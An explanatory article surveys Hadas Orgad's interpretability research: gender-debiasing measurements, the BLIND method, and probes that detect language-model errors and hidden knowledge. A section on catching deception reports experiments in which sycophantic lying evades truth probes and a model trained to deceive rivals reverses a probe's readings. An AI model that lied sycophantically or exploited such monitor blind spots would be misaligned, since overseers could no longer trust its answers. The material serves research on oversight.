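# Hadas Orgad on what language models know about their own errors

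## Hadas Orgad's research and the early work on gender bias inside models

Hadas Orgad is a computer scientist who works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Orgad's best-known paper, *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024), reports that a language model's internal states carry information about whether its answer is right. It also reports that detectors using this information mostly fail on tasks that call for a different skill, and that a model can encode the correct answer while repeatedly giving a wrong one.

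Orgad studied at the Technion in Israel from the bachelor's degree through the doctorate. The funder Schmidt Sciences names Yonatan Belinkov as the doctoral supervisor in its profile *Hadas Orgad*. Belinkov also co-wrote all of Orgad's papers in this section. Orgad's homepage lists three and a half years at Microsoft, first in software engineering and later in research, and an internship at Apple, during which Orgad did part of the work for the 2024 paper. Orgad is now a research fellow at Harvard's Kempner Institute, which describes the aim of the research on its page *Hadas Orgad* as building tools that make models safer, fairer and more reliable. In June 2026 Orgad was one of four winners of that year's Blavatnik Prize for Israeli doctoral students in computer science, according to the Technion's *Congratulations to Dr. Hadas Orgad, on Winning the Blavatnik Prize* (2026).

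The 2024 paper uses "hallucination" for any error a language model produces, including biased answers, whereas the word usually means an invented fact. Under this broader definition, Orgad's first papers, on gender bias, belong to the same subject. Those papers were also the first in which Orgad compared what a model encodes with what it does.

### What a probe can show

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It might handle "Hartford" as one token, or as "Hart" and "ford". The tokens pass through a stack of layers, each of which processes the output of the one below. Mistral-7b, one of the models in the 2024 paper, has 32 layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for every token, called the hidden state or internal representation. For the token "Hartford" at layer 15, Mistral-7b's hidden state is a list of 4,096 numbers, none of which has an obvious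 meaning on its own.

Researchers read hidden states with a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict a property from them. To probe for gender, they collect a model's hidden states for thousands of biographies, label each with the gender of the person described, and train the probe to predict the label. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, add up the results, and compare the sum with a threshold. If the probe does well on biographies outside its training data, the hidden states contain information about gender.

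A successful probe shows that a model's hidden states contain information about gender, but they may contain it even when gender has no effect on the model's answers. A probe alone therefore cannot show whether the model uses that information.

Orgad's later work uses AUC to evaluate detectors of correctness. AUC is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose a detector gives two correct answers scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two wrong answers 0.6 and 0.2. It ranks the correct answer higher in three of the four possible pairs, so its AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.

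### Debiasing that stops at the last layer

By 2022 there were many methods for removing gender bias from language models. Researchers judged them by measuring bias either in a model's behaviour on a task (extrinsic bias) or in its hidden states (intrinsic bias), but knew little about how the two were related. In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) measured both in the same models.

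Their main model was RoBERTa, a language model of about 120 million parameters, which turns a text into hidden states and does not write replies. On top of it sat a classifier that produced the answer. One task was to predict a person's occupation from a biography, using a dataset of almost 400,000 biographies called Bias in Bios. For this task the classifier was a single linear layer. The researchers debiased the model by changing its training data in one of three ways:

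- Scrubbing deletes first names and words such as "she", "husband" and "Mr".
- Subsampling drops biographies until each profession has as many women as men.
- Oversampling reaches the same balance by repeating biographies.

To measure bias in behaviour, they took the share of women in each profession whom the model classified correctly and subtracted the same share for men. They then correlated these gaps with the percentage of women in each profession. A correlation near 1 means that the model favours women most in the professions where women are already the majority. (This is one of ten behavioural measures in the study.)

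To measure gender information inside the model, they trained a probe to predict gender, first on 2% of the probing data and then on larger and larger portions, testing it each time on data it had not yet seen. The faster the probe learns, the shorter the code needed to write down all the gender labels. This saving is called compression, and higher compression means that gender is easier to extract.

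In the last step, the researchers froze the debiased RoBERTa, discarded its classifier, and trained a new one on the original, unbalanced biographies.

| Training data | Compression (gender inside) | Bias correlation before retraining | Bias correlation after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Subsampled | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

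Subsampling barely changed the gender information inside the model (the drop in compression from 4.12 to 3.57 is not statistically significant). It looked like by far the best method before retraining, but most of the bias came back with a new classifier. Sufficiency, another of the measures, compares how informative a predicted label is for men and for women. Retraining raised the subsampled model's score on this measure from 1.2 to 8.4, close to the 9.7 of a model that had not been debiased, while the scrubbed model's score rose only from 4.9 to 5.2. Oversampling made gender easier to extract, and the retrained model was slightly more biased than the one trained on the original data.

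Orgad and colleagues call the subsampling result superficial debiasing and recommend compression as a warning sign for it. The evidence for using it this way is decent but uneven. By the correlation in the table, the scrubbed and subsampled models end up equally biased, though one has twice the compression of the other. Retraining could restore little bias in the scrubbed model because scrubbing had removed little. Across all the occupation models, compression accounted for 5% of the variance in that correlation before retraining and 30% after. For sufficiency, the figures were 20% and 57%. The links were weaker with a second language model, DeBERTa, though most also grew stronger after retraining.

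The results were clearer for the other task, coreference resolution, in which a system decides whom a word refers to, such as "she" in "The physician hired the secretary because she was busy". The original model's accuracy differed by 6.6 points between sentences that fit occupational stereotypes and sentences that go against them. Adding copies of the training sentences with male and female entities swapped cut this gap to 2.3 points and also lowered compression. After retraining, the gap was 3.7 points, compared with 6.1 for the retrained original model. Using anonymisation instead, which removes names, did not help. Compression rose slightly, and the gap after retraining was 7.4 points. Compression accounted for 82% of the variance in the gap before retraining and 71% after.

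In another experiment, the researchers left the released RoBERTa model unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on top. Gender was very easy to extract from the model's hidden states, with a compression of 10.1. The bias correlation was 0.84 when the classifier learned from the original biographies, but only 0.16 when it learned from biographies balanced by subsampling. The hidden states were the same in both cases, so the classifier trained on balanced data made little use of gender information that a probe could easily extract.

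So a model can pass a behavioural test and still transfer its bias to systems built on it. Developers who download a debiased model usually add a new classifier, and the retraining experiment imitates this step. *The Impact of Intrinsic Debiasing on Downstream Tasks* (2024) cites the study for this risk and adds that internal and behavioural bias do not necessarily correlate.

### How the test changes the verdict

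All of these comparisons depend on the bias measures. In a second paper that year, *Choose Your Lenses*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) argued that the measures were less stable than the field assumed. They trained one occupation classifier on Bias in Bios and tested it on the original test set, a subsampled version and an oversampled version. This time they measured precision, which for nurses is the share of people labelled as nurses who really are nurses. They calculated the gap in precision between women and men for each profession and again correlated it with the percentage of women in the profession.

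The correlation was 0.71 on the original test set but −0.80 and −0.89 on the balanced sets. The apparent direction of the model's bias reversed even though the model had not changed.

Over 90% of the nurses in the dataset are women, so the model learns to label women as nurses too readily. In a test set with the same imbalance, precision for women is still high, because a woman labelled as a nurse usually is one. When the test set has as many male nurses as female ones, the women wrongly labelled as nurses make up a larger share of all women given that label, and precision for women drops. Orgad and Belinkov prefer balanced test sets because they think the data for measuring a model's bias should itself be as unbiased as possible. However, the results also depend on how the set is balanced. Sufficiency was 1.9 on the original set, 0.7 when they balanced it by repeating biographies, and 9.2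 when they balanced it by removing some.

They also applied the argument to the earlier study's own internal measure, compression. Compression had correlated fairly well with sufficiency ($r^2 = 0.567$) when the probe was run on hidden states for the same biographies used to test the classifier. When they ran the probe on sentences from Winobias, the coreference test set, the correlation almost disappeared ($r^2 = 0.025$). A probe's result therefore depends on the dataset as well as the model, and it may not predict behaviour on other data.

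Common practice left researchers exposed to this problem. Orgad and Belinkov reviewed 36 papers, mostly on methods for reducing gender bias, and about a third reported no behavioural measure. Nearly all the rest used three or fewer for any task, typically without explaining the choice. Orgad and Belinkov advise researchers to hold either the dataset or the metric fixed while varying the other, to balance the test data, and to either report many metrics or explain what harm the chosen one captures. Better curation alone may not be enough. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2025) cleaned up two stereotype benchmarks to a common standard and evaluated them in the same way, but still got inconsistent results.

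### Predicting when a model will succeed

Most debiasing methods require researchers to specify in advance which bias to remove, and many need a label for the gender or race of the person behind every training example. These labels are expensive and sometimes impossible to collect. Orgad and Belinkov (2022) proposed *BLIND*, a method that doesn't need them, and published it in 2023.

The idea starts from shortcuts. If a model leans on a simple cue, such as a pronoun that hints at an occupation, its successes and mistakes should be easy to predict. BLIND therefore trains a second, much smaller model next to the main one:

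1. The main model reads a training example, computes a hidden state and predicts a label.
2. The second model, called the success detector, reads only that hidden state and estimates whether the main model's prediction is correct. It never sees the label or learns what the task is.
3. If the detector turns out to be confidently right, the example counts for less in the main model's training.
4. Both models update, and the detector's targets change as the main model improves. The detector's own training signal does not flow back into the main model.

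The loss for one example is

$$(1 - p)^{\gamma} \cdot (-\log q)$$

where $q$ is the probability that the main model gives to the correct label, $p$ is the probability that the detector gives to what actually happened (success or failure), and $\gamma$ sets how harsh the discount is. With $\gamma = 2$, an example on which the detector is 90% sure and right keeps 1% of its weight, while one on which it is undecided keeps 25%. With $\gamma = 0$ the method reduces to ordinary training. In principle predictable failures lose weight too. In practice the discount fell mostly on easy examples: with the language model BERT, the detector gave better than even odds to the true outcome for about 95% of the main model's successes, and for only 22% of its failures on one task and 33% on the other.

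The two tasks were predicting occupations and judging whether a tweet is happy or sad. For the tweets, the bias was racial, with African American English as a stand-in for the writer's race. On occupation prediction with BERT, BLIND lowered the bias correlation from 0.81 to 0.69 and sufficiency from 1.56 to 1.10, while accuracy fell from 86.4% to 82.6%. The average size of the gap between women and men barely changed (0.136 before, 0.137 after). On tweets, the average gap between the groups shrank from 0.267 to 0.240, and accuracy fell by about two points.

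These gains are modest. A version of the method that used race labels reduced the gap on tweets to 0.124. On occupations, scrubbing gendered words gave a lower sufficiency score than BLIND (0.90) with almost no loss of accuracy. Orgad and Belinkov also trained the detector on random labels as a control and report that the results did not differ significantly from ordinary training. This supports the claim that the detector's signal matters, although for DeBERTa on tweets, the detailed results show the same average gap, 0.243, for BLIND and the control. More surprisingly, when they probed BERT afterwards, they found that harsher discounts made gender or race harder to extract from the hidden states, even though the method used no labels for either.

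The success detector is a single linear layer on a hidden state, which makes it a probe for correctness, nearly two years before *LLMs Know More Than They Show*. The probe was weak. With BERT, it was right 85% of the time on occupations and 76% on tweets, but the main model got about 83% and 76% of its test examples right, so a detector that always predicted success would have been almost as accurate. AUC is a better score here because it gives no credit for always predicting the more common outcome. Orgad and Belinkov noticed that the detector had trouble with failures and suggested that a stronger one might debias better.

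BLIND was tested only on short English texts, with gender treated as binary and one dialect standing in for race. Its main selling point is that it needs no demographic labels, but without them users cannot easily check what bias is left, so Orgad and Belinkov advise collecting a small labelled set for that purpose. As in the two other papers, the models were small by current standards and each was fine-tuned for one narrow task, mostly with a fixed list of possible answers. The results therefore did not show whether a probe could pick out the mistakes of a model that writes free text.

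## Detecting errors from a model's internal states, and why the detectors fail on other tasks

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* applied the probe for correctness, previously used on small fine-tuned classifiers, to models that write free text. Orgad and colleagues used Mistral-7b, Llama3-8b and an instruction-tuned version of each.

### Finding the tokens that hold the answer

The ten datasets call for different skills. TriviaQA, HotpotQA and a new set of questions about film roles test factual recall. Winobias, Winogrande and NLI test common-sense reasoning, and Winobias also exposes gender stereotypes. The rest cover arithmetic (Math), the sentiment of film reviews (IMDB), and questions to answer from a supplied text (Natural Questions and a second version of HotpotQA). The steps were the same for each model and dataset:

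1. The model answers each question in free text by greedy decoding, which takes the most probable next token at every step.
2. The researchers label a response correct if the right answer appears in it before any wrong one, and drop refusals. (On Natural Questions this rule missed some correct answers, so a language model did the grading.)
3. They find the exact answer tokens, which state the answer itself, so that changing them changes whether the response is correct. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", these are the tokens of "Hartford".
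4. They train a linear probe (logistic regression) on the hidden state of one token at one layer. Most datasets supply 10,000 training examples, and a validation set decides which layer to use.

The third step was new. Earlier studies usually probed the last token of the response or of the question. The end of the response was a natural choice because a model processes text from left to right, so only the last token's hidden state can draw on all of it. Many of those studies also forced short answers, so the last token was the answer or close to it. In a long response, the text may have moved on to something else by the last token.

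The model computes the hidden state at the end of the question before it writes anything, so this state can reflect how likely the model is to answer correctly, but not which answer it goes on to give. If the model answers correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, the state is the same both times.

The researchers located the exact answer in a correct response by searching for the known right answer. For wrong responses to open questions, they had Mistral-7b-instruct copy out the short answer, and dropped the question if five attempts failed. Because these procedures differ, a probe could in principle learn where the extracted text tends to end instead of whether it is correct. This probably doesn't explain most of the benefit, which is also large on Winobias, where the answer is one of two professions and simple rules can find it.

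A deployed detector would not have the right answer to search for. In a trial on 1,000 TriviaQA responses per model, each model successfully extracted the short answer from 95% to 99% of its own responses.

### How well the probe detects errors

The table gives AUCs for Mistral-7b-instruct. The logit-based score is the lowest logit among the exact answer tokens, where a logit is the raw score that a model gives to a token before converting the scores into probabilities. This was the strongest logit-based score overall.

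| Detector | TriviaQA | Winobias | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Probe at the last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Logit-based score | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Probing the exact answer instead of the last token raises the probe's score by between 0.10 and 0.18. Orgad and colleagues also probed every layer and token position. The signal was strong right after the question, faded as the response went on, peaked at the exact answer, and rose again towards the end, though not as high. Middle and later layers usually worked best.

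On Winobias, the logit-based score is barely better than guessing, and using the lowest logit over the whole response raises it only to 0.59. The model assigns about as much confidence to its wrong answers as to its right ones, but a probe can still distinguish most of the wrong answers from the right ones.

The appendix has exceptions to the main text's claim that the probe outperforms every other method. On TriviaQA with the base Mistral-7b, the lowest probability among the exact answer tokens has an AUC of 0.85, against 0.84 for the probe. With the base Llama3-8b, both score 0.82. The probability score needs no training, whereas the probe needs thousands of labelled responses, so there is little reason to prefer the probe for trivia questions with a base model. There is more reason to use it with the instruction-tuned Mistral, where the probability score's AUC drops to 0.74 and the probe's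 stays at 0.85.

NLI is a stranger exception. With the base Mistral-7b, the average logit over the exact answer scores 0.93 and the probe 0.84, but the average probability over the same tokens scores 0.02, which means it ranks answers almost perfectly in the wrong order. The logit and probability scores may both reflect something other than confidence.

### Testing the probes on other tasks

If a model had one internal signal for "this is correct", a probe trained on trivia should also find errors in arithmetic. Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on the others. They used the token and layer that worked best for the test dataset, which should favour transfer. They then computed

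$$\max(\text{AUC},\ 1 - \text{AUC}) - \text{AUC}_{\text{logit}}$$

The first term counts a signal even if it is reversed. The second term is the logit-based score's performance on the test dataset, with no training.

Suppose a probe trained on film reviews has an AUC of 0.30 on Math with Mistral-7b-instruct (an invented figure). It mostly ranks wrong answers above right ones, so the first term is 1 − 0.30 = 0.70. The logit-based score on Math is 0.71, which makes the difference −0.01. The probe therefore adds nothing to the output scores, even though 0.70 alone looks like decent transfer. On Winobias, where the logit-based score is 0.53, the same 0.70 would be a gain of 0.17.

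Before the subtraction, most pairs of datasets scored above 0.5, in line with earlier reports of a general truth signal. After it, few pairs showed any gain. The exceptions fell mainly into two groups, factual recall (TriviaQA, HotpotQA and the film roles) and common-sense reasoning (Winobias, Winogrande and NLI). Orgad and colleagues concluded that models have many "skill-specific" ways of encoding truthfulness and no universal one. This grouping doesn't account for why probes transferred better from TriviaQA to Math than from Math to TriviaQA, which the researchers don't explain. The other three models showed similar broad patterns but differed in detail.

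The evidence is stronger for the factual group, because its logit-based scores are between 0.74 and 0.77 and a transferred probe has to be good to beat them. In the common-sense group, the logit-based scores are between 0.48 and 0.54, so any probe that does better than guessing shows a gain. The probe's score in this comparison also cannot fall below 0.5, even if the probe is useless.

### Equal scores can come from different information

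On their project page, Orgad and colleagues attribute much of the raw transfer to information that is also available in the model's output. The subtraction doesn't establish this, because two detectors can have the same AUC and make different mistakes.

Two detectors can have the same AUC and still complement each other. For example, one detector might rank two right answers (R1 and R2) and two wrong ones (W1 and W2) in the order R1, W1, R2, W2, from most to least likely to be correct, while another ranks them R2, W2, R1, W1. Each orders three of the four right–wrong pairs correctly, so both have an AUC of 0.75. Adding the two detectors' ranks puts both right answers ahead of both wrong ones, for an AUC of 1. The difference between the detectors' AUCs is zero, which does not show this benefit from combining them.

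A better test would combine the transferred probe with the logit-based score, or try the probe only on answers where the output scores are uninformative. The paper reports neither, but Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, ran the second kind of test within a single task. Three models of eight or nine billion parameters answered numerical questions about company filings, and Wang resampled each answer eight times. Among answers on which all eight samples agreed, probes had AUCs of 0.68 to 0.77, compared with 0.55 to 0.63 for each model's best output score. The probes therefore captured some information that the output scores missed.

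That advantage disappeared when Wang moved the probes to a second set of financial questions, where their AUC fell by 0.07 to 0.16. In medical question answering, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that probes can fail even when moved from one collection of exam questions to another. This supports Orgad and colleagues' practical conclusion and suggests that "skill" may be too broad a category for predicting where a probe will work.

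One possible reason probes fail on other tasks is that they learn cues specific to a dataset. As a control, Wang trained a probe on a model with random weights, which has no knowledge of finance. The probe still reached an AUC of about 0.63 from surface features of the text. Such features can correlate with errors in one dataset but not in another.

### Is there a general direction for truth?

The weights of a linear probe define a direction in the space of hidden states. In 2023, Marks and Tegmark reported directions that separate true statements from false ones and carry over to new topics. On two Llama 2 models, a probe trained on numerical comparisons was 97% accurate on statements about Spanish–English translation. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared this with a classifier given only the wording of the statements, which was 49% accurate, so wording alone cannot explain the transfer. But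 a probe trained only on "larger than" statements correctly classified just 7% of "smaller than" statements on the smaller model and 55% on the larger one.

Negation causes similar reversals. In 2024 Bürger and colleagues proposed that models represent truth along two directions. One separates true from false sentences whatever the wording, and the other flips when a sentence contains "not". A probe trained only on sentences without "not" can pick up a mixture of the two and fail on negated ones. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that whether this happens depends on the layer. In layers 4 to 10 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" ranked false negated sentences above true ones almost every time. In the middle layers it handled them well. Truth also became detectable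 at later layers for arithmetic than for simple facts, so a study of a single layer can easily mistake a result specific to that layer for a general property.

The two sides also measured different things. Marks and Tegmark gave models ready-made statements, whereas Orgad and colleagues probed answers the models wrote themselves. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, compared the two settings in a small pilot with 817 examples. On supplied right and wrong answers, their best probe had an AUC of 0.943. To test transfer, they used a simpler detector, the direction from the average hidden state of right supplied answers to that of wrong ones. On answers the model generated, this detector's AUC was 0.477, no better than guessing. Comparing that with 0.943 overstates the drop, because the simpler detector is also weaker on supplied answers (0.834 on average in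 the main experiments, against 0.952 for the full probe). A model could therefore have a general direction for statements it reads and also narrower signals for its own mistakes.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that general and specific directions exist side by side. They built sets of true and false statements of five types:

- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
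- empirical
- logical
- fictional (facts within an invented world)
- ethical

In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, probes trained on any one type worked well on the other four but failed on sycophantic lying, with an AUC of about 0.55. To create the sycophantic examples, the researchers asked the model a science or maths question on its own, then asked it again with a note from a supposed expert who favoured a different answer. They kept the cases in which the model switched to the expert's answer. A probe trained on all the types, including sycophantic lying, did well on all of them.

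Failed transfer therefore doesn't show that tasks share no signal, because a probe trained on one task may learn a direction specific to that task even though a more general one is available. Orgad and colleagues showed only that single-task probes are unreliable on other tasks, and they suggested training on more diverse data as a remedy. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern on five question-answering datasets. Probes trained on one dataset had AUCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on the others, and training on several together raised the range to 0.73 to 0.91.

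However, a jointly trained probe might do well on every type it has seen by adding together a separate direction for each, so its success doesn't prove that the model has a single signal for truth either. Ying and colleagues raise this possibility, and their intervention experiment fits it. They added directions to the internal computations of a smaller Llama model and measured how strongly it preferred right answers to wrong ones. Most type-specific directions strengthened the preference slightly, while the general direction weakened it.

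Tests on kinds of data absent from training are more informative. Ying and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues in which probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% in accuracy on new ones, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred robustly. A direction that is useful for many kinds of factual truth probably exists, but training on a single task is a poor way to find it.

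### What this means for catching deception

Some researchers hope to use probes to catch a model that gives a false answer while encoding the true one. The sycophancy result is a reason for caution, because a probe can appear to generalize across five kinds of truth and still miss sycophantic lying, which is common. The training that turns a base model into a chatbot seems to make these lies harder to detect. Probes trained on four of the truth types had an AUC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but only 0.62 in the chat version.

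A probe's predictions can also be reversed when a model deceives. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, trained models to play a game in which the prompt includes a secret bit (0 or 1) and the model is rewarded for reporting it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With Gemma-2-9B, a truth probe trained only on conversations with allies had an average AUC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. The true bit and the answer the game rewards are always the same with an ally and opposite with a rival, so training only on ally conversations doesn't determine which of the two the probe tracks. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUC of 1.000, which shows that the true bit was still readable.

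The game is artificial because the prompt contains the bit, but the same ambiguity can affect any probe trained only on honest behaviour. The game also shows a limit of the 2024 transfer test, whose rule $\max(\text{AUC}, 1 - \text{AUC})$ turns a score of 0.006 into 0.994. The rule is reasonable for testing whether hidden states contain the information, but a monitor in use has no labels with which to detect that its readings have flipped, and this one would have classified nearly every lie as true.

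Including deceptive examples in the training data is only a partial fix, because developers cannot collect examples of a kind of deception they haven't thought of. Ying and colleagues recommend making the data as varied as possible and not assuming that it covers everything.

### How well hallucination probes work in 2026

Within a single task, probes are good enough to help decide which answers a person should check. In Wang's financial test with Qwen3-8B, a reviewer who checked the 20% of answers that the probe rated worst would catch 45% of all errors. Selecting the same share by asking the model whether its own answers were true would catch 37%, and selecting at random would catch 20%.

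Simple confidence scores are sometimes competitive with probes. For code written by Qwen2.5-Coder, *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.703 for the model's output probabilities and 0.677 for a probe.

Results are better when the detector can compare a response with its source. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) looked for claims that the supplied documents do not support. They had a second model read the documents, the question and the finished response, and probed that model's hidden states rather than those of the model that wrote the response. Across four such models, AUCs on the main test were 0.879 to 0.894. So a good detector of this kind of error doesn't need access to whatever the writing model encodes about its own mistakes.

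The probes still transferred unevenly. On a second benchmark, they scored 0.837 to 0.943 on question answering but only 0.643 to 0.704 on summaries, even though their training data had included summaries.

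## Correct answers that a model encodes but does not give

The detectors in the previous section evaluated one answer per question. Orgad and colleagues also sampled many answers to the same question to test whether a model's hidden states can be used to predict the kind of error it tends to make, and whether a probe can find a correct answer that the model rarely gives.

### Sorting errors by repeated sampling

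A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has a different problem from one that gives a new answer at each attempt. To tell such cases apart, the researchers drew 30 answers to each TriviaQA question at temperature 1, so the model picked each token at random according to its probabilities. They defined five types of case and trained a probe to separate each type from the rest. The probe's only input was the hidden state of the answer from greedy decoding, so it had to predict the type of the 30 samples from a single answer. The table gives the range of AUCs across the four models.

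| Type | Rule, out of 30 samples | AUC of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer at least half the time | 0.85–0.88 |
| Consistently correct | It is right at least half the time | 0.81–0.88 |
| Consistently incorrect | It gives the same wrong answer at least half the time | 0.59–0.67 |
| Two competing answers | A right and a wrong answer each appear at least 5 times, with counts no more than 5 apart | 0.61–0.68 |
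| Many answers | It gives more than 10 different answers | 0.84–0.90 |

When asked which letter appears in no US state's name, Mistral-7b-instruct answered Q in 15 of 30 samples and X in the other 15. It gave more than 20 names when asked who wrote the 2013 novel *The Kill List*, and named the right author, Frederick Forsyth, once. These types of error can overlap, because a model may give one wrong answer 15 times and a dozen different names in the other 15 samples. Together they account for 96% of this model's errors on TriviaQA.

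The probe is good at recognising questions on which the model's answers vary, but poor at recognising consistent errors. This weakness matters because asking again won't expose an error that the model repeats. The AUC for consistent errors was much higher on Winobias, at 0.79 to 0.90, but each Winobias question has only two possible answers, so predicting a consistent error is almost the same task as detecting an error. On Math the AUC ranged from 0.69 to 0.91, so the problem may be worst for recalled facts.

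Orgad and colleagues suggest matching the remedy to the type of error, for example by looking up documents when a model is consistently wrong. For trivia questions, their probe does not predict consistent errors well enough for this to work.

### Letting the probe choose the answer

In the next experiment, the correctness probe scored all 30 answers to a question, and the researchers kept the answer with the highest score. In error detection, a probe can get a good AUC by identifying which questions are difficult, but that does not help in choosing among 30 answers to the same question.

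One question was which town in southeast Wales became a UNESCO World Heritage Site in 2000. Mistral-7b-instruct answered "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon", the correct answer, once. The probe picked Blaenavon, while a majority vote would pick Caerleon and a random choice would pick Blaenavon one time in 30.

The table shows this model's accuracy on TriviaQA under each way of choosing.

| Questions | Greedy decoding | Random choice | Majority vote | Probe |
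|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Mostly correct | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Mostly wrong, but correct at least once | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Two competing answers | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Many answers, correct at least once | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.56 |

Majority vote scores 0 on questions the model mostly gets wrong, because that group only includes questions where one wrong answer makes up at least half of the samples. Random choice is a more informative baseline there, and the probe still beats it by 38 points. On questions the model mostly gets right, the grouping favours majority vote, which beats the probe by 10 points. The comparison over all questions is therefore the fairest, and there the probe scores four points higher than majority vote and eight higher than greedy decoding.

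The probe doesn't help the base Mistral-7b on TriviaQA, where its accuracy is 0.62, compared with 0.63 for greedy decoding and 0.65 for majority vote. This fits the earlier finding that output probabilities detect this model's trivia errors about as well as a probe does. On the other two tasks, the probe helps a lot. Its accuracy is 0.60 on Math, compared with 0.49 for majority vote, and 0.83 on Winobias, compared with 0.69 for greedy decoding.

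Orgad and colleagues offer the test as a diagnosis, not a remedy. If a probe can often find the right answer where the model prefers a wrong one, the hidden states contain information that the model's choice of answer doesn't reflect. However, they didn't compare the probe with choosing the answer that has the best output score, so some of this information may also be available in the output.

### Measuring hidden knowledge

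Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, made that comparison. Orgad is one of the authors. They started by defining knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For a question $q$, let $C$ be the set of correct answers, $W$ the set of plausible wrong ones, and $S(q,a)$ the score that some method gives to answer $a$. The model's knowledge according to that method is the share of correct–wrong pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

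$$K = \frac{1}{|C| \cdot |W|} \sum_{a \in C} \sum_{b \in W} \mathbb{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,b)\right]$$

The term in the sum is 1 when the correct answer wins and 0 otherwise. (The full definition averages $K$ over different phrasings of the question, but the study used one phrasing.)

Suppose the question is where the Empire State Building is, and a method gives these invented scores: New York City 0.6, Chicago 0.5, NYC 0.3, Boston 0.2 and Philadelphia 0.1. Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the three wrong ones gives six pairs. "New York City" scores higher than all three wrong answers, but "NYC" scores higher than only Boston and Philadelphia, so $K$ is 5/6. Perfect knowledge would require the correct answer to score higher in all six pairs.

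A model has hidden knowledge if a method that reads its internal computations gives a higher average $K$ than any method that uses only its output probabilities. Gekhman and colleagues used a linear probe as the internal method and tried three external ones:

- the probability that the model generates the answer
- the same probability adjusted for the answer's length
- the probability that the model calls the answer correct when asked to judge it.

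The researchers tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions. The questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author, because these facts are hard to guess and usually have one clear answer. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from each model and added the reference answer by hand if the model hadn't produced it. Another language model labelled each answer correct or wrong, and was over 99% accurate when the researchers checked it.

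The probe had the highest average $K$ for every model and every kind of question. On average, it scored 40% higher than the best external method, which was always asking the model to judge an answer. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. These percentages are relative, so a rise from 0.50 to 0.70 would count as 40%. Asking the model to judge an answer worked well enough with Llama to account for the small gap there, which shows that the size of the gap depends on how well researchers use the output.

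The methods gave different results on a question about who makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its name with a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012, and it never generated the reference answer, "Volvo Buses". Across six candidate answers, $K$ was 3/8 by output probability, 5/8 by asking the model to judge, and 8/8 by the probe. But the probe scored "Volvo Buses" at only 0.465. A detector with a cutoff at 0.5 would have rejected every answer, so a perfect $K$ doesn't mean that a detector would accept the right one.

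In 56% of questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, though the model had never generated it. When Gekhman and colleagues counted only the cases where the reference answer had an output probability below 0.01, the share was 7.2% of questions.

The practical gains were smaller. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy from 21.2% with greedy decoding to 23.7%, a relative improvement of 12%. Choosing the answer with the highest output probability gave 22.3%, so reading the hidden states added only 1.4 points. When the researchers put the reference answer among the candidates, the probe's accuracy rose to 32.0%. Methods that only choose among sampled answers therefore cannot achieve most of the potential improvement.

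### Does the model know the answer, or does the probe?

A probe learns from labelled answers, so the knowledge it shows might come from its training rather than from the model. To guard against this, Gekhman and colleagues removed training questions that also appeared in the test set. For relations such as marriage, where one fact can appear in both directions, they also made sure that nobody who was the subject of a training question was the answer to a test question, or the reverse. The probe is linear and learned from only 2,000 questions, and half as many worked nearly as well, so it seems unlikely to contain the name of a test subject's spouse.

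They also trained the probe mainly on questions the model could answer. For each one, they paired the model's correct greedy answer with a wrong answer it gave at a higher temperature. If they had used correct answers to some questions and wrong answers to others, the probe might have learned to recognise questions the model can answer, which wouldn't help it rank answers to the same question. And because the wrong answers came from the model, the probe couldn't succeed just by rejecting answers the model would never give.

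The probe could still have learned what right answers tend to look like. The correct training answers all matched the reference answer exactly, while the wrong ones came from sampling at temperature 2, which produces more erratic text. Clean, standard names might therefore score well regardless of the question. Scoring the answers without their questions would test this.

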